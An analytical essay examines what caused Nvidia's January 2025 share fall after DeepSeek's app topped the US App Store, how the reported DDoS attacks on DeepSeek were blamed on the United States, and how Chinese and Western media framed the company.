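Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) put the app's success and the selloff in one headline, but attributed the fall in Asian shares to DeepSeek's claim about training costs. That claim was a month old. Nvidia's shares had reached a record close on 6 January, after DeepSeek published the V3 report, and American AI shares rallied on 22 January, two days after R1 came out, when investors were enthusiastic about Stargate. Carew and colleagues dated V3's launch to 10 January, the app's launch date, which made the cost claim look newer than it was.

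So something other than the cost claim must explain why the fall came on 27 January. The App Store ranking is one possible explanation that fits the timing. The app passed ChatGPT on Sunday, American time, and the selling began a few hours later in Asia, where SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and partner in Stargate, lost 8.3 per cent. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, guessed on Monday that DeepSeek's sudden arrival at the top had "helped drive today's stock market reaction".

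That weekend, newspapers that had ignored V3 were writing about R1, Andreessen and other investors were praising it, and Chinese state-linked accounts were promoting DeepSeek. On Saturday 25 January Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, published a long essay called *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, which well-known technology investors shared with large audiences. Emanuel argued that Nvidia's profit margins were too high to last because rival chipmakers were improving, Google and Amazon were designing their own chips, and new software was making it easier to do without Nvidia's. His last reason was DeepSeek's efficiency.

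Emanuel's essay in one respect explains the fall better than the App Store ranking does, because it was about Nvidia's value and the ranking was about a free app. But if investors had been acting on his argument about competition, Broadcom and Marvell should have held up, because they help Google and Amazon design rival chips. Broadcom's shares fell by 17.4 per cent and Marvell's by 19.1 per cent, both more than Nvidia's. If the essay moved the market, it was probably because of what it said about DeepSeek.

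A tariff dispute that weekend seems unlikely to have caused the fall. On Sunday Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs of 25 per cent in a dispute over deportation flights, but Colombia backed down. General fear about trade would also have hit shares outside AI, and the Dow Jones index, which has fewer technology companies, was flat at midday on Monday.

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study, which estimates how the share would have moved given the rest of the market and attributes the difference to the news. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) simply compares price changes after R1 with those after Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, without adjusting for the wider market. It describes the reaction to R1 as delayed until 24–27 January, "after adoption data and third-party analyses had circulated", so the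 App Store ranking may have played a part. But that account rests on market commentary, and the paper warns against reading the price changes as causal estimates.

Adjusting for the wider market's fall would make little difference. Even if Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the S&P 500, that fall accounts for only 3 of the 17 percentage points. The bigger problem is that the study measures a single trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's close, and most of the possible causes occurred while the American market was shut. One price change can't show how much each of them contributed. Trading in share futures, which resumed on Sunday evening, might help establish the order of events, but not their separate effects.

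Data on public attention do not settle what caused the fall either. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how interest in DeepSeek spread on the social network, places the peak of mainstream attention on 27 January. It bases that date on the App Store ranking, the press coverage and the market reaction, so using the date as evidence that attention moved the market would be circular.

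The same excitement that led investors to sell may also have produced the ranking. NBC DFW attributed the app's rise past ChatGPT to the weekend's enthusiasm. If so, the ranking and the sell-off would have come close together even if no investor had looked at Apple's chart. The cost claim probably determined which shares fell, and the weekend's publicity determined when. The ranking was a memorable part of that publicity, and Gruber may well be right that it contributed, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

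### The recovery and the "DeepSeek shock"

Nvidia's shares were up nearly 6 per cent in Frankfurt the next day, according to Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025), and closed almost 9 per cent higher in New York. Trump's tariffs pushed the price below $100 in April, and it did not close above its 24 January level until June. On 29 October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

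Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, writes that the fall reversed once buyers decided that more efficient AI would increase demand for chips. This explanation is plausible for the first rebound, but less so for a recovery that took more than four months and spanned a tariff crisis.

"DeepSeek moment" became market shorthand for the sudden fear that a cheap Chinese model would undercut American AI. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was an obvious candidate for another such moment. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6 per cent between the closes of 15 and 17 July, and calls this reaction immediate. Investors had taken a week to respond to R1, and perhaps they reacted faster this time because they were watching for a similar release.

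By November 2026 the press was comparing falls in Nvidia's shares with the DeepSeek fall, even though DeepSeek had little to do with them. Nvidia's market capitalisation had reached a record of about $5.76 trillion on 6 October, according to Wall Street Journal figures in 金融界's *英伟达跌掉一个亚马逊！* (2026). Sen (2026) made the comparison in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*, when the shares lost 9.26 per cent on 5 November. Two weeks later they lost 14 per cent in a day, which Phillips (2026) called the worst day since DeepSeek in *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe*.

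This time the shares fell because of doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a report that the American financial regulator was examining the company's accounts. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) adds tighter credit and the weak start of Anthropic's newly listed shares.

The January 2025 fall remained the largest one-day loss in dollars. The 2026 losses below are calculated from the closing prices in Ehsan, in Parry and Backus (2026), *Dow drops below Pam Bondi threshold of 50,000 as Nvidia shares slide*, and in Phillips (2026), *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*, using Ehsan's count of 24.15 billion shares.

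| Date | Previous close | Close | Fall | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | $142.62 | $118.42 | 17.0% | $593 billion |
| 5 November 2026 | $200.13 | $181.60 | 9.3% | $447 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | $145.98 | $125.53 | 14.0% | $494 billion |

No day between the first two could have broken the record either. Nvidia's value peaked at about $5.88 trillion during trading, according to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026), and no fall in that period was larger than 9.26 per cent, so the most it could have lost in a day was about $544 billion. Few other companies are big enough to break the record, since even one worth $4 trillion would have to lose almost 15 per cent of its value in a day.

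The 2026 sell-off was worse over longer periods. Nvidia lost about $901 billion in the week to 20 November, a record for any company, and closed at a lower price than on the Friday before the DeepSeek sell-off. On Monday 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier, and the shares rose 33 per cent, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*. That took them to about $167, well above their level before DeepSeek. They fell again two days later and were down 26 per cent for the month by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

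## How the media used the ranking and the reported cyberattack

On Monday 27 January 2025, with its app first on the US chart, DeepSeek posted a notice on its status page. "Due to large-scale malicious attacks on DeepSeek's services, we are temporarily limiting registrations," it wrote, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. Existing users could still log in. The trouble had begun at about 8.33 am in New York, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) puts the announcement of the attacks at six minutes past midnight in China, or 11.06 am in New York.

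The restrictions then changed several times. CyberScoop's *DeepSeek AI claims services are facing ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* (2025) describes a pause in new registrations, soon replaced by a message that "registration may be busy". The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reported that for a time DeepSeek accepted only phone numbers with China's country code, +86. According to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek experiences outages and 'large-scale malicious attacks' amid overwhelming popularity*, some people managed to register again once the "busy" message appeared, but problems continued on Tuesday. Landi (2025) reported in *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* that by 6 February the warning had gone and sign-ups were working.

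Despite all this, DeepSeek was still ahead of ChatGPT on the chart a week after the surge, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). People could download the app even when they couldn't open an account, so some of the Americans who kept DeepSeek in first place that week may never have used it.

### Attack or overload

DeepSeek did not say what kind of attack it faced or who was behind it, but some reporters added their own details. Pandagle wrote in *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* that the company had confirmed an "intrusion", although DeepSeek's notice did not mention anyone breaking in.

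Two Chinese security firms did detect distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines until it can't answer its real users. NSFOCUS, which sells protection against such attacks, recorded five waves between 20 and 27 January. Two hit the chat service and three hit the interface that connects other companies' software to DeepSeek's models. XLab, the research lab of the security firm QAX, saw attacks on 20 January and from 22 to 26 January, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025).

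Both firms named reflection as the main method. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Since the two firms agree on the method and their dates are consistent, someone was very probably attacking DeepSeek. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) relies on XLab for the link to DeepSeek, so it is not a third confirmation.

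It is harder to show that the attacks caused Monday's trouble. The last wave NSFOCUS recorded before the notice began at 6.09 pm China time. If it lasted the average 35 minutes, it ended nearly three hours before the trouble began. The attacks XLab saw on 27 January are a more plausible cause, because the main method changed that day to requests relayed through proxy servers, which imitate ordinary visits and are harder to filter out. But an outside firm can easily confuse such requests with real visitors, and DeepSeek had many real visitors, since its estimated downloads had more than doubled over the weekend.

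The service had also failed before the reported cyberattack. Pandagle lists a website outage on 14 January and problems with the R1 interface on 26 January. Bloomberg named both causes, sudden popularity and attacks, in the headline *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025).

Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told Landi that closing registration was the "most logical" defence, because attackers without an account can't make requests that use a lot of computing power. An overloaded company also has reason to turn new users away to save computing power, so the limit is consistent with either an attack or heavy demand. DeepSeek probably had both, and only its own traffic records could show how much each contributed.

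Bill Conner, who runs the software firm Jitterbit, suggested to Landi that DeepSeek had limited sign-ups "strategically" because of security concerns abroad, including Australia's ban on the app. The ban can't explain the original limit, because Australia didn't ban the app from government devices until 4 February, a week later.

### The claim that the attack came from the United States

On 29 January, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that the attacks on DeepSeek came from American IP addresses. Wang Hui, a security expert at QAX, told CCTV that "all are from the US", according to *Chinese state media blames US for cyberattack that disrupted DeepSeek* (Sankaran, 2025).

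QAX's own lab, XLab, gave the Global Times much narrower findings. Only the password-guessing attacks used exclusively American addresses, and half of those were exits of VPNs, which route a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. The addresses XLab listed for the floods of relayed requests were mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. NSFOCUS placed 20 per cent of the attack infrastructure it observed in the United States, 17 per cent in Britain and 9 per cent in Australia.

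The timing also counts against the claim. XLab saw the password guessing begin at 3 am China time on 28 January, about three hours after DeepSeek announced the attacks. The password guessing was the only part of the attack that came entirely from American addresses, and it started too late to be what made DeepSeek limit registrations.

An IP address can identify the machine or network that delivered the traffic, but not who controlled the machine. The machine may be a VPN exit or a stranger's hacked router, and in a reflection attack the victim sees the addresses of the misused servers rather than the attacker's. NSFOCUS thought the attackers were using servers around the world to hide their location, which is a reason not to infer their nationality from the addresses.

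NSFOCUS inferred that the attackers were a professional team, partly because new attacks followed when DeepSeek moved its services to a new address. This is weak evidence of skill, because DeepSeek's domain names stayed the same and anyone who looked them up would have found the new address. The next wave that NSFOCUS recorded also came 13 hours after the announcement.

XLab's next report gave more support to the idea that professionals carried out the attacks. Early on 30 January, XLab saw two botnets (networks of hacked devices), HailBot and RapperBot, join the attacks. Both regularly attacked targets in many countries for paying customers, and XLab compared them to "professional hitmen", according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

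Huanqiu, the paper's Chinese-language site, then warned of "state-level" involvement in such attacks. In the same article, Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, said the people behind the botnets were hard to trace because so many groups reuse the same leaked code. He still thought RapperBot's operators had an American cultural background. He judged HailBot's operators hostile to China because their code contained text apparently meant to frame the country.

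American prosecutors later supported his guess about RapperBot. In August 2025 they charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. The case also shows how much investigators with legal powers can learn from an address. They started with a control server in Arizona, identified the PayPal account that had paid for it, and used that to find Foltz's email account.

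But Foltz's location does not establish who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported from the criminal complaint that RapperBot's customers chose the targets, and that the most lucrative customers were extorting online businesses, including gambling companies in China. RapperBot had more victims in China than in any other country. It also attacked a US government network and, according to QAX, the American platform X (Global Times, *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*, 2025). Foltz admitted wiping the user and attack logs about once a week, and the surviving attack data begin in April 2025, so the customer behind the January attack may never be identified.

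The accusation against the United States therefore relies on IP addresses that can't support it. The attacker could have been American or from almost anywhere else.

### American praise in the Chinese press

The Global Times reported DeepSeek's first place on Monday morning in *Chinese AI app DeepSeek tops Apple App Store's free downloads in China* (2025). The article is timestamped 10.47 am in Beijing, or 9.47 pm on Sunday in New York, so the app had passed ChatGPT by then. The paper stressed that DeepSeek led in both China and the United States. It relied on Americans for evidence of quality, quoting Andreessen's praise of R1 and an executive at a San Francisco hardware company, both via the Wall Street Journal.

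In *Why is Chinese AI startup DeepSeek stirring up the tech world?* (2025), China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted DeepSeek's founder and otherwise only people from American companies and universities. It also wrote that R1 had risen to the top of Apple's App Store chart, confusing the model with the app, as some Western outlets had.

Xinhua wrongly quoted Andreessen as saying that DeepSeek's cost was "a stark contrast to the hundreds of millions, if not billions" that American companies typically invest. He made no such comparison in either of his posts about R1. CNN reporter Goldman made it himself in *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup that shook the tech world?*, after mentioning Andreessen in the previous paragraph.

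The Indian news agency ANI rewrote the CNN article on 28 January. Its rewrite, *DeepSeek's R1*, has the words "stark contrast" one sentence after Andreessen's name, still as the reporter's own. Xinhua probably took the words from there, or from a similar rewritten article, and mistook them for Andreessen's. An earlier version of Xinhua's article, carried by LINE Today, contains the same error.

This small mistake presented a journalist's summary of DeepSeek's own cost claim as the judgement of a famous American investor. An academic study of media coverage later reproduced the mistake when it quoted the sentence as an example of positive reporting in Chinese media.

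### What People's Daily told readers at home and abroad

Praise from abroad was much less prominent in the commentaries that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published for readers in China. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) compared the newspaper's Chinese website with its Italian edition over two months. Lupano found 27 commentaries naming DeepSeek on the Chinese site, the first on 6 February, ten days after the app led the US chart. The Italian edition published 15 relevant articles, beginning on 31 January.

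The domestic commentaries said little about DeepSeek or its founder, Liang Wenfeng. They usually grouped the company with five other young companies as the "six little dragons of Hangzhou" and presented the group's success as a national achievement under the Party's leadership. Only the first commentary discussed the technology in any detail or quoted foreign and Chinese elites to support a triumphant tone. The writers called China a "major country" in science and treated becoming a "strong country" as a future goal. Many of the commentaries followed President Xi's meeting with technology entrepreneurs on 17 February and urged private companies to serve national development.

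The tone was more assertive for Italian readers. The first article began with the fall in American shares and claimed that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry. Another presented Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's models on its platform as recognition of DeepSeek's growing strength.

Lupano concludes that official media are more measured at home than abroad. Her examples fit this, but the two collections differ in genre as well as audience. The Chinese collection contains only commentaries, while the Italian one includes news reports because the edition published so few opinion pieces. A news report about a market crash will sound more dramatic than an essay on economic policy.

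The word "invincibility", which Lupano reads as a war metaphor, may not have been a Chinese choice either, because ANI's rewrite of the CNN article had already described the American industry's "aura of invincibility". The date of the first Chinese commentary is also weak evidence of official caution, since China's New Year holiday lasted until 4 February and the study did not cover news reports on the Chinese site.

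### Rivalry, panic and security in the Western press

Western outlets often wrote about DeepSeek as if it were the Chinese state. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* (2025) attributed the fall in American shares to "China's announcement" of a cheap and capable AI, although DeepSeek is a private company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (2025) opened by describing a "frenzy" over a chatbot that was upending markets and fuelling debate about competition between the United States and China.

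The ranking suited this kind of story because it had a Chinese winner and an American loser. Reuters reported in *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* that DeepSeek had overtaken ChatGPT, and immediately added that this had raised doubts about American companies' spending on AI. A chart of free downloads can't show whether a data centre is worth building. The relevant evidence was DeepSeek's cost claim, which Reuters had mentioned one sentence earlier.

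Security was the third theme. CyberScoop's report on the attack also described DeepSeek's privacy policy, under which the company stored users' data in China and collected their keystroke patterns. It also covered tests in which the security firm Kela got R1 to produce instructions for making explosives and toxins. These details were reasonable to include for people who had just downloaded the app, but they had little to do with the attack, and readers could easily come to see DeepSeek as the threat rather than the reported victim. The Record likewise added a passage on hackers based in China who had tried to trick OpenAI's employees.

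Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, criticised the focus on rivalry in an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. She called it a common stereotype that every Chinese business acts to compete with America. After R1 came out, she read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers. They were proud of the work and discussed technical problems with researchers at American companies, and she got the impression that they saw it mainly as a scientific advance.

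She explains the stereotype partly by practical obstacles. Chinese founders avoid foreign reporters because they expect their words to end up in a story about China and the United States. China gives foreign outlets few journalism visas, and its own citizens usually can't work for those outlets as correspondents there. Reporters with little access to DeepSeek will tend to quote American investors, analysts and politicians, who talk about what the company means for the United States.

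Zhou did not say that politics was irrelevant, which would be hard to argue when export controls had shaped which chips DeepSeek could buy and Trump had called its release a wake-up call. Her criticism is strongest on motives, because a government can want an AI company to succeed for reasons the company's researchers do not share. The same criticism applies to the People's Daily, whose commentators were as quick to treat DeepSeek's work as a national achievement as Western reporters were to see a national challenge in it.

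### Measuring the difference in tone

The study that repeated Xinhua's misquotation also compared the tone of 27 English-language articles, 14 from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. Software classified 1,039 statements as positive, neutral or negative.

| Outlets | Statements | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 490 | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Western | 549 | 8% | 66% | 27% |

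Chinese outlets were more positive and Western ones more negative, but about two-thirds of the statements on each side were neutral. The association between an outlet's origin and its tone was small (Cramér's V of 0.179, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

The difference was statistically significant, but the test assumes that the 1,039 statements are independent. They came from only 27 articles, and sentences in one article tend to share a tone, so a few unusually gloomy articles could account for much of the gap.

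The software also rated the tone of each sentence regardless of its subject. A sentence about American shares losing a trillion dollars in value counted as negative even if the reporter admired DeepSeek, and much of the negative language in Chinese articles was aimed at American export controls. The figures therefore roughly describe the tone of these articles, not how favourable each country's press was to DeepSeek.

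### State-linked accounts and the peak of attention

Reuters reported on 30 January, in an article carried by Business Recorder, that Chinese state-linked accounts had promoted DeepSeek online days before U.S. tech stocks fell. It cited the analysis firm Graphika, which found that diplomats, embassies and state media had spread coverage of R1 on X, Facebook, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, along with the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance.

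That wording suggests a link between the campaign and the fall, but the finding doesn't show that one caused the other. Graphika would have needed evidence that the posts reached investors and changed what they did. The published findings establish only that the accounts were active. The accounts were also spreading existing media coverage, at a time when American investors with large followings were praising R1 independently of Beijing.

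Graphika's own timeline gives little support to a causal claim. The firm saw a small rise in discussion of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on X after R1's release on 20 January, and a much larger one that began on Friday 24 January and grew over the weekend. The published findings cover discussion in general and do not include the share that came from state-linked accounts. Graphika also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a subscription that tracks Chinese state influence online.

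Attention on Bluesky also rose in two steps. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* followed 17 groups of users, six connected with AI and eleven with academic subjects. In the groups closest to AI, posts about DeepSeek rose slightly after R1 came out. The others stayed mostly quiet until 27 January, when, according to the study, mainstream attention peaked.

Activity on Bluesky itself peaked slightly later. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate, it peaked on 28 January, between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of the 27th. The researchers counted anyone who had posted about DeepSeek in the previous 24 hours, so the busiest period ran roughly from midday on the 27th to midday on the 28th. Most of these users were posting about DeepSeek during and after the sell-off.

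These groups are not typical of the public or of investors, and even among the computer scientists, fewer than one in ten posted about DeepSeek in January and February. Still, across all the groups, this was the largest burst of posts about any of five major AI model families between January 2025 and August 2026. It soon died down, and DeepSeek never drew comparable attention there again.
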